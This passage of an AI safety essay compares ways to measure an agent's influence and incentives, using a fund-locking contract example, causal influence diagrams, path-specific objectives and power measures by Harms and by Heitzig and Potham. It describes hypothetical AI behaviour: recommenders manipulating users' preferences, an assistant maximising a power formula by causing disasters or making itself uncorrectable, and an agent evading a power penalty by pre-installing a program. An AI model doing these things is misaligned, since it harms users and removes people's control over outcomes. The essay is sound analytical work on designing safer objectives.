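The graphical requirement for an impact incentive is looser than for a control incentive. X and at least one utility node must lie downstream of the decision, but X does not have to affect the utility. If X is not downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the agent does not need to change X to pursue its objective.

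| Variable in the fund diagram | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Payment | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Trustees' choice | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Project B's jobs | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

Carey describes the impact incentive as the more inclusive of the two incentives. This is true of the incentives a graph allows, but in a particular model it depends on the baseline. If the trustees are certain to choose A, an agent can act optimally by staying silent. Then there is no impact incentive relative to silence, even though the contract still has an instrumental control incentive.

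By time 1, after Lock, the agent's only decision is what to request. The fund ignores requests, so the graph has no arrow from the request to the payment. Nothing the agent could control or affect leads to its utility, so both kinds of incentive disappear. Value of control would return if the agent came to want B overnight. Control over the payment would then be worth 1 to it, because the contract for A would give it nothing.

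The incentives at time 0 also depend on the agent's situation, not on whether it signs, so an agent that broke down just before signing would have faced the same decision and incentives. An investigator who already knows that someone signed learns little from these incentives, but a designer could use them to predict the signature and remove the opportunity to sign.

### Removing the incentive but not the influence

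The standard safety example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user in order to get clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility. The system might, for instance, provoke strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The changed opinions then have no path to the utility, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them.

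Koen Holtman, who also designed the safety interlock mentioned earlier, showed how this could help. Suppose the system suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the site the first time they don't click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading it they click on every panda post that follows. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary click maximiser would choose pandas. The redesigned system ignores the change in taste, so it estimates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts and chooses cats.

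An arrow still runs from the posts to the user's opinions. Holtman pointed out that if every available post changes opinions, the system will change them whatever it shows.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious objection, illustrated with a mobile game. The game's matching system chooses an opponent for a new player and is designed to get the player to spend money. It can pick either of two equally strong opponents, one with a longsword and the other with a much flashier and more expensive sword. The swords are equally good, and the player knows this at first, but after losing to the flashy sword, the player overrates it and buys one.

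The designers therefore have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. The player learns from either match that swords are useful. A player with the original ranking would then buy the cheaper sword, so the system no longer gains by choosing the flashy opponent.

If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally expensive mace, and watching an opponent use a mace also teaches the player how to fight with one, the match changes both the player's knowledge and their ranking. The redesigned system has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces but keeping the original ranking, and its data contain no such player. The theory that players buy maces because their ranking changed and the theory that they buy maces because they have learned to use them fit the data equally well. If the system adopts the second theory, it predicts a mace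 purchase even with the ranking held fixed. It then chooses the opponent with the mace, and the player's ranking changes just as it did before the redesign.

More varied data might not solve this. Armstrong and Gorman imagined an artist who buys the mace for its looks and never notices how powerful the weapons are. If only players like the artist keep their original ranking after seeing the mace, the system will base its treatment of everyone on them.

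Carey and colleagues had already warned, in general terms, that the absence of an incentive is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for the one in question. In the second game, the player's knowledge is a proxy for the ranking.

Everitt and his co-authors agreed that a variable without a control incentive is not necessarily safe from the agent's influence. They renamed the 2020 paper's "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive". In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain that "instrumental" separates control that serves the agent's goal from control that arises as a side effect or through shared information. They also planned further work on Armstrong and Gorman's problem.

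Armstrong thought the problem was worse than an ordinary side effect, because the system could learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The mace example supports him. The new name is more accurate, but the system still picks the same opponent.

Holtman suggested holding the player's knowledge fixed as well. This deals with the second variable, but the more variables the designers fix, the less the system can increase sales. He thought choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

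### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the recommender redesign into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if designers cannot easily specify a reward for it and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent then maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate variable Z:

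U(a, with Z set to Z_ā)

This is the utility of taking action a while Z behaves as it would have after a default action ā. (The choice of default action is another version of the baseline problem.) The agent's real choice no longer affects the Z that counts towards its utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In one test, an agent wanted to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long path gave a reward of 1 and the short path a reward of 10, but a person was standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective that treated the person's position as fixed gained nothing by pushing, so it took the long path.

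The agent could still respond if the person ended up in the river for another reason. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act randomly 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. They considered this sensible, because taking the long way by then would help nobody. But the agent would also take advantage of damage it had caused itself, as long as the damage was accidental.

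The method therefore also relies on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that unintended influence on the delicate variable is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. Proving that a variable is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one harmful accident.

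A second experiment tested a case without stability. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. The better a system predicted what a user liked, the more often it showed the same topics, which increased the drift even when the system had no incentive to cause it.

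This method is particularly ill-suited to an irrevocable contract. Suppose the designers treat the contract as delicate, with silence at time 0 as the default action, and the agent plans to request A at time 1. The agent expects 5/8 whether it waits or signs, because its objective is still calculated as if no contract existed. It is therefore indifferent to signing, and would sign if doing so spared it a meeting. The contract would then bind the trustees as firmly as if the agent had signed in order to bind them.

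Impact penalties deal with the side effect, but they create a new incentive. Suppose the designers subtract λδ from the agent's utility, where δ is the change in Project B's jobs from their baseline. The jobs now affect the agent's utility, so they lie on a path from the decision to a utility node. This makes an instrumental control incentive on the jobs possible, where there was none before. The agent might protect the jobs by letting the trustees decide, or it might sign for A anyway and find a way to stop Project B's staff from leaving.

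Carey considers this appropriate when designers know how a variable should behave and want the system to prevent any drift. For example, a recommender might be meant to protect users from political extremists who post on the platform. A path-specific objective suits designers who instead want to let people change their minds freely while giving the system no incentive to change them.

### When one decision depends on another

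The definitions so far assume a single decision. Carey uses a combination lock to show what changes when there are more. The lock has two dials, numbered 0 to 9, and opens only when both are at 9. An agent sets the first dial and then the second. If it sets the first to 9, the second dial has an instrumental control incentive, because setting that dial to 9 opens the lock. If it sets the first to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever the agent does next, so the second dial has no such incentive.

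An incentive at one decision therefore depends on the agent's policy at the others. Carey defines four versions, each of which implies the one below it:

1. The incentive is present whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions.
2. It is present under every optimal policy.
3. It is present under at least one optimal policy.
4. It is present under at least one policy of any kind.

The second dial meets every version except the first. Every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9, so the second dial matters under each of these policies.

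The full fund example gives a different result. The agent now chooses among Wait, Take over and Lock at time 0, and makes its request at time 1. After Take over, requesting A gives a utility of 1 and requesting B gives 0, so the payment has an instrumental control incentive at time 1. After Lock, the request makes no difference, so there is no such incentive. An agent that wants A can get an optimal result after either move. The payment therefore meets the third version but fails the second.

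If the agent could not take over, Lock would be its only optimal move. The incentive at time 1 would then satisfy only the fourth version, because it would appear only if the agent had made the worse choice and waited. An evaluator who considered only optimal policies would find no incentive to control the payment at time 1, because the agent would already have settled the payment.

The single-decision criteria can still rule out incentives if the analyst turns every other decision into an ordinary node and applies the criteria to the one that remains. If the graph lacks the necessary path, all four versions of the incentive are absent. In the fund diagram with both decisions, a path runs from the request through the payment to the utility, so this check cannot rule out the incentive at time 1. The analyst has to examine the policies to find out which versions apply.

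### Where the agent begins

The result can also change when the analyst draws the same system differently. Carey credits one example, about Q-learning, to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Q-learning is a training method in which a program estimates the reward to expect from each action in each state and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

One diagram treats the whole program as the agent. Its action (the decision) changes the next state of the world, which affects its reward (the utility), so the next state can have an instrumental control incentive. This matches the common concern that such programs may learn to shape their surroundings.

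A second diagram treats only the part of the program that picks the highest estimate as the agent. Its utility is that estimate, which depends on the current state and the action but not on what happens next. The next state is therefore only a side effect, and the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive, even though the program is the same and takes the same actions.

In the fund example, a program could store an estimate of 1 for signing for A and 1/4 for staying silent. The contract has an instrumental control incentive under the first diagram but not under the second, because there the utility is a number already stored in the program. The program signs in both cases, and the contract binds the fund.

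Impact incentives are less sensitive to this choice. In both diagrams, the contract and a utility node lie downstream of the decision and signing is the only optimal move, so the impact relative to silence is the same. This is a good reason to check for impact incentives as well, especially when a developer draws the diagram of its own system. Carey suggests that more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms might settle which variables count as decisions, but notes that the result would still depend on which variables the analyst treats as mechanisms.

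### What the graph leaves open

A graph can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. If the graph contains the path that an incentive requires, then at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but the model that describes the real system may not. Carey says that researchers don't yet know how often incentives are present when the graph allows them.

The graph also doesn't show the size of an agent's influence. Locking the fund looks the same in the diagram whether the trustees would have chosen A with probability 0.25 or 0.97. A full model contains the probabilities, but an instrumental control incentive requires only that two expected utilities differ, so a difference of 0.03 counts as much as one of 0.75. The impact incentive takes size into account through a threshold, but the analyst has to choose the threshold and the distance function.

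Drawing the graph requires knowing which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is easier than it sounds for AI systems, because many of the causal links follow from the designer's own choices. They also acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. Lock changes a relationship in this way, because the request affects the payment only until the agent signs. A single diagram for both periods would have to keep the arrow from the request to the payment, so it would allow an incentive at time 1 even after the contract had made every request pointless.

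The fund diagram also has no arrow from the agent's policy to the trustees' behaviour, so the trustees in it choose in the same way whatever policy the agent adopts. Real trustees who expected the agent to sign might bind the fund first, and the agent might then have a reason to hide its plans from them. The diagram would wrongly rule out any incentive to influence the trustees.

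## How far the outcome depends on what the agent wanted

An influence diagram takes the agent's goal as given, and counterfactual influence compares one action or policy with another. An analyst can also change the goal and check whether the outcome changes with it. If the fund would have paid B had the agent wanted B, then the payment depends on what the agent wanted, regardless of whether the agent brought it about through a request, a takeover or a contract.

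### Acting on one's own values

Max Harms, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a measure of this kind in 2024. He wanted an AI system that people could always correct because its only goal was to keep its human principal, the person it works for, in control. He therefore needed a way to calculate how much power the principal has. The formula doesn't require a human, so it also works for the agent in the fund example.

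Harms defines power as the expected gain from acting on one's own values instead of randomly drawn ones:

power = average over goals v and v′ of [value to v if the action comes from v − value to v if the action comes from v′]

Both goals come from the same fixed distribution, and v judges both outcomes.

Each of the four goals from before favours a different project. An agent that can lock any project gets 1 by signing for its favourite. If it signed according to a randomly chosen goal instead, its favourite would get the money a quarter of the time, so its power is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. An agent that can only make a request gets 5/8 by asking for its favourite and 1/4 from a random request, so its power is 3/8, while a broken agent's power is 0.

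These numbers equal the distances from waiting silently in the earlier sections only because the trustees had no favourite. If the trustees would choose A with probability 0.97, locking A moves the payment by only 0.03. The agent's power is still 3/4, because Harms compares the agent's goal with other goals it might have had, and the agent could have overruled the trustees just as easily with a contract for B.

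Harms illustrates the measure with a queen whose servants bring her meals. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite 90% of the time. If the servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. But if they ignore her orders and work out her favourite from her body language, her power drops to 0, although she now gets pizza at every meal. Harms gets this result by letting her body language express the random goal v′ in both halves of the comparison, so that only her order differs.

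The distribution of goals gives more weight to simpler ones and doesn't depend on what the principal probably wants. If it contained only her actual goal, v and v′ would always be the same and her power would be 0. If it followed her real values, an AI system could often raise her score by making those values more random. A fixed distribution also avoids a problem with mutual information between actions and payments, which was 0 for an agent certain to lock A. Harms's score for that agent is 3/4 however predictable it is.

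We can calculate the mutual information between the goal and the payment using the same distribution. If all four goals are equally likely, it is 2 bits for an agent that locks its favourite and about 0.45 bits for one that requests it.

Mutual information and Harms's score can differ. If the trustees could tell which project the agent wanted and paid it without a request, the payment would carry 2 bits about the goal, but Harms's score would be 0. If spiteful trustees always paid the project after the one requested, mutual information would again be 2 bits, but Harms's score would be −1/4, because the agent would do better by requesting a project at random.

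Both measures miss influence that doesn't depend on the agent's goal. If someone bullies the agent into signing for A regardless of what it wants, both measures are 0, even though the signature changes the payment by 3/4.

### Before and after the signature

The scores also depend on when the analyst changes the goal. If the agent comes to want B before it signs, it signs for B and the fund pays B. If it comes to want B overnight, after signing for A, the fund still pays A. The table gives Harms's measure, with mutual information in brackets.

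| When the goal changes | Wait, then request | Take over, then request | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before time 0 | 3/8 (0.45 bits) | 3/4 (2 bits) | 3/4 (2 bits) |
| Between time 0 and time 1 | 3/8 (0.45 bits) | 3/4 (2 bits) | 0 (0 bits) |

If the analyst varies the goal the agent had when it signed, Lock and Take over are equally powerful. If the analyst varies the goal it had at the later date, Lock looks the same as a breakdown, as it did with empowerment. The analyst therefore has to vary the goal at signing, even if the agent has since changed its mind or ceased to exist.

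Harms had a similar problem with principals who change their minds. He gave the principal separate values at each time step and first tried averaging her power over all the steps. But a system maximising this average might never fully drop an early order to make paperclips, even after she withdrew it, because her earlier values would count as much as her current ones. He preferred to give the present much more weight.

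Neither choice measures influence very well. Averaging the two dates gives Lock 3/8, the same as a polite request, while counting only the present gives it 0 at time 1. Reporting a separate score for each date seems better, because the drop from 3/4 to 0 shows that the agent's earlier goal settled the payment and that its later goals can't change it.

### Why the contract is not an agent

At time 1, the payment depends on the contract, not on anything the agent now wants. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The contract would not change in this way, which is a reason not to treat it as the powerful party.

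Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can run left or right across ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so running right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this before settling on a policy, it runs left and still succeeds 70% of the time. If the change comes after that, the mouse runs right and succeeds only 30% of the time. They call the first kind of change a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention.

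Suppose the contract identifies project A by a bank account number, and the bank reassigns that number to B. If this happens after the signature, the fund pays B because nothing in the contract adapts, so the contract fails the test. The agent passes because it would have written a different number if it had known about the change in advance.

Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats in the same way. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes.

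This answers the first section's question about who should get the credit for the payment. The contract carries out the agent's choice, which responded to reasons only while the agent was making it. A delegate that notices the new account number and corrects the payment is an agent in its own right, while one with a frozen policy is closer to the contract.

Kenton and colleagues also turned their definition into a procedure. They give every variable a mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's rule for making it. An analyst changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system adapt, and records which other mechanisms change. Two checks then identify the agent's decisions and utilities:

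- A decision's mechanism responds to changes further along the causal chain, but stops responding if the decision no longer has any effects.
- A utility is a variable whose mechanism still affects the decision after the analyst cuts off everything the variable itself affects.

In the fund example, the signature is a decision because the agent would sign differently if the fund read contracts differently, but would have no reason to adapt if the fund ignored contracts.

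The procedure provably finds the right diagram under several assumptions. For instance, agents must always choose an optimal policy, be able to respond to each change, and break ties in a fixed order. The last assumption matters for the fund because Lock and Take over are equally good for an agent that wants A. If the agent switched between them for no reason, the analyst could mistake this for adaptation. The procedure also needs many experiments, which are easy to run in a simulation but usually impossible with a real contract.

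In a discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post about a related measure, one participant suggested that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, would count as an agent under the definition. Another agreed that this follows from the definition but thought it was far from the ordinary meaning of "agent". The broad definition is useful for assigning influence because it directs attention to the training process that produced a frozen system.

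### How improbable the result was

An analyst who knows what an agent wants can also start from the result and ask how likely such a good one was by default. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, expressed this in bits:

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / default probability of an outcome at least as good)

No outcome is better for the agent than a payment to A, and the trustees would choose A with probability 1/4 if left to themselves. Lock therefore scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

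In the simplest case, Yudkowsky counts the possible outcomes instead of using their probabilities. This works for the original fund but makes the score depend on how many outcomes are listed. Adding four projects that the trustees would never consider raises Lock's score to 3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the default probabilities, which keeps Lock's score at 2 bits. The paper also extends the measure to actions by averaging over their possible outcomes. A request for A scores 5/8 × 2 = 1.25 bits, because payments to B, C and D score 0.

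A broken agent that wanted A would score half a bit on average, because the trustees choose A a quarter of the time anyway and the agent scores the full 2 bits when they do. Anyone else who wanted A would score the same. Optimisation power compares a result with a set of preferences, so it doesn't measure whether the agent with those preferences caused the result. Subtracting the half bit leaves 1.5 bits for Lock, 0.75 for a request and 0 for the breakdown, which are in the same proportions as Harms's scores.

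Yudkowsky presented improbably good results as strong evidence that something was optimising for them. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the inference depends on what the suspected optimiser would have achieved. If any optimiser nearby would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was acting. Similarly, if the only agent near the fund wanted B, a payment to A would suggest that the agent had not interfered.

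The score also doesn't show where the optimising took place. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their optimising once, when they built it, but Deep Blue has to find good moves in every game. If a contract directs ten yearly payments to A, and the trustees would have chosen independently each year, the payments score 20 bits in total. The agent signed only once, so an investigator who looked for 2 bits of effort each year would find none.

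Another commenter imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. The system vaporises the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin would probably have landed tails about half the time anyway. The score measures only how unlikely the goal was to be met by chance, so it leaves out everything the system did to meet it.

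Participants in the later discussion also disagreed about the default. One argued that finding the right default distribution is almost the whole problem, because it has to account for why a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Another defended Yudkowsky's measure by saying he meant it to depend on an observer's beliefs. On that view, the score measures how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they thought nothing was optimising. This is a reasonable use of the measure, but it makes Lock's score depend on the observer. If the observer already expected the trustees to choose A with probability 0.97, Lock scores only 0.04 bits.

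The original formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers an alternative, based on work by John Wentworth, that uses numerical utilities, so the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utility. Lock would score 0.75 bits higher than silence if the agent valued A at 1, and 7.5 bits higher if it valued A at 10, although the agent would behave the same way in both cases. Measuring each outcome against the worst one removes this dependence on scale, but the score then changes when someone adds an imaginary terrible outcome to the list. A follow-up later in 2023 showed that no measure could meet all the authors' requirements at once.

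### Planned and accidental contracts

An agent can also bind the fund without meaning to. Suppose it signs a stack of papers unread to leave early, and one of them is the contract for A. The signature still changes the payment by 3/4. If the agent happens to like A, its optimisation power is 2 bits, the same as when it signed on purpose.

In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a test for whether an agent intends to affect an outcome. Suppose the outcome were guaranteed to turn out as it does after the agent's action. If some alternative action would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent intends to affect that outcome. The guarantee must include only what is needed to make the alternative at least as good. Of the results the agent thinks possible, it intends the one it values most.

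Suppose the alternative to the planned contract is silence, which is normally worth 1/4 to the agent but would be worth 1 if the fund were certain to pay A anyway. The agent would then have no need to sign, so it intended the payment. It didn't intend the layoffs at Project B, even if it knew they would follow, because guaranteeing them would not make silence any better.

For the accidental contract, the calculation uses the agent's own beliefs. The agent thinks the papers have nothing to do with the payment and signs them only to leave early. Guaranteeing the payment it expects would give it no more reason to refuse to sign, so it did not intend to affect the payment. It did intend to leave early, because it would have no reason to sign if it were guaranteed that it could leave early anyway.

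The result depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. If Take over is allowed, it is worth 1 to the agent without any guarantee about the payment, so the guarantee is unnecessary and the test finds no intent behind a contract that the agent signed deliberately. If Take over is even slightly worse than Lock, the test finds intent again. This seems to be a flaw in the test, since having a second way to get A shouldn't make the first one accidental.

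Ward and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to causal influence diagrams and used it to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement learning agents from their behaviour. Their approach resembles the adaptation test in *Discovering Agents* because it tests whether an agent would choose differently if the outcome were already guaranteed. An evaluator can sometimes do this by telling the agent that the outcome is guaranteed and watching what it does.

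Intent matters for blame and for predicting what an agent will do next. An agent that planned the contract will probably look for another way to get A if someone blocks it, while the one that left early won't. But the fund is equally bound in both cases, so a low score for intent doesn't indicate how much control the trustees have lost.

### What happens when a system maximises Harms's formula

In 2025, Harms reported that his formula would reward an AI system for ruining the world. We can see how by adding an assistant that controls the payment to the fund example. The assistant can see both what the agent requests and what it really wants, for instance by reading the agent's diary.

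Let f(w, r) be the outcome the assistant produces when the real goal is w and the request expresses goal r. If requests always reveal the goal behind them, Harms's formula becomes:

power = average over v and v′ of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

The assistant can maximise it as follows:

1. In the first term, the request comes from v but the real goal is v′, so the two usually differ. The assistant raises this term by granting the request.
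2. In the second term, the request and the real goal are both v′, so they always match. This term has a minus sign, so the assistant gains by making the outcome bad for v. It doesn't know v, but it can choose an outcome that almost every goal ranks near the bottom.
3. If v and v′ happen to be the same, the two terms cancel. Ruining the outcome then costs the assistant nothing.

The best rule is therefore to grant any request that doesn't match the real goal and cause a disaster whenever the request does match. Since people normally ask for what they want, the assistant would cause a disaster almost every time.

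An obedient assistant, which always pays the requested project, gives the agent a power of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Suppose the assistant can also bankrupt all four projects, an outcome worth −1 to every goal. Under the ruinous rule, the first term is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/2 and the second is −1. The agent's power is then 1/2 − (−1) = 3/2, twice what it had with the obedient assistant.

Harms had expected the formula to produce obedience, because an assistant that doesn't know v can't do much to harm v in particular, but he overlooked that it could harm nearly every goal at once. He also pointed out that the assistant could easily ruin things by making itself impossible to correct, the opposite of what he wanted. In his 2024 work, he had already worried that the subtracted term might reward outcomes that suit one goal and are terrible for others, but he had left this for further thought.

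The obvious fix is to drop the second term and maximise the first, which gives the obedient assistant a score of 1 and the ruinous one 1/2. But Harms worried that if a request were unclear, the system might gather power while it waited for the principal to explain what she meant, since most goals are easier to achieve with more resources.

Harms also considered drawing a third goal, v*, and using it as the real goal in the second term. The request and the real goal would then be unrelated in both terms, so the assistant could no longer pick out the second term by checking whether they match. The obedient assistant still scores 3/4, and the ruinous one falls to 9/16. He thought this version probably removed the incentive, but it was more complicated, kept the minus sign, and didn't seem to capture what power means.

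Both repairs become weaker as the number of goals grows. If there are a million equally likely goals instead of four, the obedient assistant's lead shrinks to about two millionths under the first repair and one millionth under the second, because a randomly drawn request almost never matches a randomly drawn real goal. Both formulas therefore give almost no weight to cases where people ask for what they want, although people nearly always do. An assistant would cause the disaster if it gained even slightly from it in some other way.

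Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. The main lesson he drew was not to trust his own mathematics. He had warned readers from the start that the formula was probably wrong, but none of them seemed to notice this problem, and he found it only while working on a toy example at someone else's request. He still thinks correctability is a promising target for AI systems. In 2024 he already expected training on carefully chosen examples of correctable behaviour to work better than training on a formula.

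### Using the formula only to measure

The score of 3/4 for Lock is still valid, because an analyst who calculates the agent's power over the fund doesn't rebuild the fund to get a higher number. But a high score doesn't always mean control. The agent with the ruinous assistant scores 3/2, yet all four projects go bankrupt whenever the agent asks for what it wants.

Mutual information between the agent's real goal and the outcome detects this. If the agent always asks for its favourite, the outcome is the same disaster every time, so it carries 0 bits of information about the goal. It is therefore useful to calculate both measures and, if they differ greatly, to find out how the outcome responds to the goal.

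The ruinous rule also requires a route by which the agent's real goal can affect the outcome other than through its action. The original fund has no such route, because the trustees see only the request and the contract contains only the name of a project. Anything that spoiled the result of a request for A would also spoil it for an agent that really wanted A.

Even without a second route, the score rises when more is at stake for the agent. Suppose each contract also bankrupted the three projects it didn't name, and their supporters valued this at −1. A random contract would then be worth 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 to the agent on average, and the agent's power would rise from 3/4 to 3/2. This is reasonable for a measure of influence, because more now depends on what the agent wants, but it gives a system trying to increase someone's power a reason to make losing more painful for that person.

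Using the score as a penalty gives an agent an incentive to lower it. Suppose designers penalize an agent for its own power, calculated by changing its goal just before time 0. The day before, an agent that wants A could install a simple program that signs for A at time 0, whatever the agent wants by then. The agent's power at time 0 would be 0, but the fund would still pay A. To capture this influence, the designers would have to vary the goal from before the agent installed the program.

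## What other people can no longer change

An agent can reduce its own influence score to 0 by installing a program that will sign a contract the next day, but the trustees lose just as much control over the outcome as if the agent had signed the contract itself. An analyst can therefore leave the agent out of the calculation and measure how much the outcome still depends on everyone else's choices.

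For the fund, the simplest version is the trustees' own empowerment over the payment, treating them as a single body. They have 2 bits if the agent waits and stays silent, because they can pay any of the four projects, and they also have 2 bits if the agent breaks down at time 0. After Lock, they have 0 bits.

This fall is the same size no matter how likely the trustees were to choose A, even in the earlier case where Lock deviated from the baseline by only 0.03.

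This measure still counts options, as the measures in the first section did, but the options belong to other people instead of the agent. The level at time 1 is hard to interpret by itself, since trustees who never had any say over the fund would score 0 too. Lock shows up as a fall from 2 bits, so the analyst still needs a baseline, which here is the agent waiting in silence.

### A measure of human power

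Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a fuller measure, which they propose as an AI system's entire objective. Like Harms, they consider many goals a person might have instead of trying to learn the real one. A goal is a set of states, and a person achieves it if the world enters one of them. The calculation has five steps:

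1. Predict how each person would pursue each goal g. The person rates an action a in state s by assuming that the AI system will respond in the worst way it has not ruled out: Q(s, g, a) = min over the AI system's actions of E[U(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)], averaged over what the person expects other people to do. U is 1 if the next state s′ achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is a discount factor. The person acts partly from habit and otherwise tends to pick highly rated actions, with some mistakes.
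2. Calculate Vᵉ(s, g), the discounted probability that the person achieves the goal, given this predicted behaviour and what the AI system will really do.
3. Combine the goals into the person's power in bits: W(s) = log₂ [sum over g of Vᵉ(s, g)^ζ].
4. Combine the people: U_r(s) = −[sum over people of 2^(−ξW)]^η.
5. Add up U_r over all future steps, discounting later ones. The AI system then favours actions that make this total larger, without always taking the best one.

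Setting ζ above 1 gives more weight to goals that a person can achieve reliably. Heitzig and Potham use ζ = 2. A person who can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty then scores log₂ k bits, and a person facing one fixed outcome scores 0. If chance picks among k equally likely outcomes whatever the person does, the score is −log₂ k bits.

The table shows both measures for the trustees, without discounting and assuming they make no mistakes. The decision to honour a request is modelled as a coin toss outside their control.

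| Course of action | Trustees' empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then stay silent | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Wait, then request A | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Take over, then stay silent | 2 bits | −2 bits |
| Take over, promise to stay silent | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Lock A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lock a lottery among the projects | 0 bits | −2 bits |

The lottery contract, which scored 0 as a deviation from the baseline, ties for the lowest score here.

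"Take over" also scores −2 bits before the agent uses it. The trustees expect the agent to overrule any choice they make, so they see no reason to prefer one project, and they choose at random. A binding promise to stay silent restores the full 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham assume this pessimism because it gives the AI system a reason to make such promises, but they don't claim that people are this pessimistic.

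Step 4 protects people who have little power. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain from giving unlimited power to one other person who already has such a choice. The protection is limited, because giving that power to two such people would be enough to make up for the loss. In general, the protection holds against k other people if k is at most 2^ξ − 1 (Heitzig and Potham, 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*). Protecting one person against ten others requires ξ to be about 3.5.

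They also suggest using the measure to limit an AI system that has some other task. The system could take an action only if people's expected long-term power would be at least as good as if it stayed at today's level forever. Suppose the fund pays out every year. Waiting silently would pass this test, and a permanent contract for A would fail. A contract starting in year 50 would also fail if nothing else changed, although discounting made its deviation from the baseline look small. But the agent could still pass the test with that contract by giving the trustees more power before it starts. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and η = 1.1, about half a bit of extra power for the first 50 years would make up for losing all their power afterwards.

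Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested the objective in one small gridworld. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham first trained a model of the person's behaviour and then trained the robot. They ran the whole process five times with different random seeds, and each time the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

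This is encouraging evidence that a robot can learn to be useful without knowing what someone wants. The experiment doesn't test how the objective divides power, because it involved only one person and the robot had no task of its own that could conflict with that person's power. The robot also couldn't set up anything irrevocable, so the evidence that such a system would avoid Lock comes from the formula rather than the experiment.

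### One actor narrowing another's choices

Researchers studying traffic measure a similar loss over much shorter periods. If one car pulls out quickly at a junction, another may have to brake. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, count how many safe moves the first driver leaves the second:

reduction = (n_default − n_actual) / n_default

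n_actual is the number of moves the second driver could make without a collision, given what the first driver did. n_default is the number there would have been if the first driver had made a prescribed default move. They need a default because a driver can't simply do nothing, since stopping also affects other people. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the second driver has no safe move left and negative if the first driver has given them more room.

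In one example, two agents stand in a lane and the default is to stay still. If both do so, the first agent has four safe moves and the second has six. If each steps towards the other, the first has three and the second has five. The second agent therefore scores 1/4 for narrowing the first one's choices, and the first agent scores 1/6 for narrowing the second's. The same step scores higher when the other agent had fewer safe moves to begin with. If the default were for everyone to move one square to the right, the first agent's step would be the default move and would score 0.

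In the fund example, we can call a choice feasible if the fund would carry it out. The trustees have four feasible choices if the agent stays silent and one after Lock, so Lock removes three of the four and scores 3/4. Lock gets the same score even if the trustees were almost certain to choose A.

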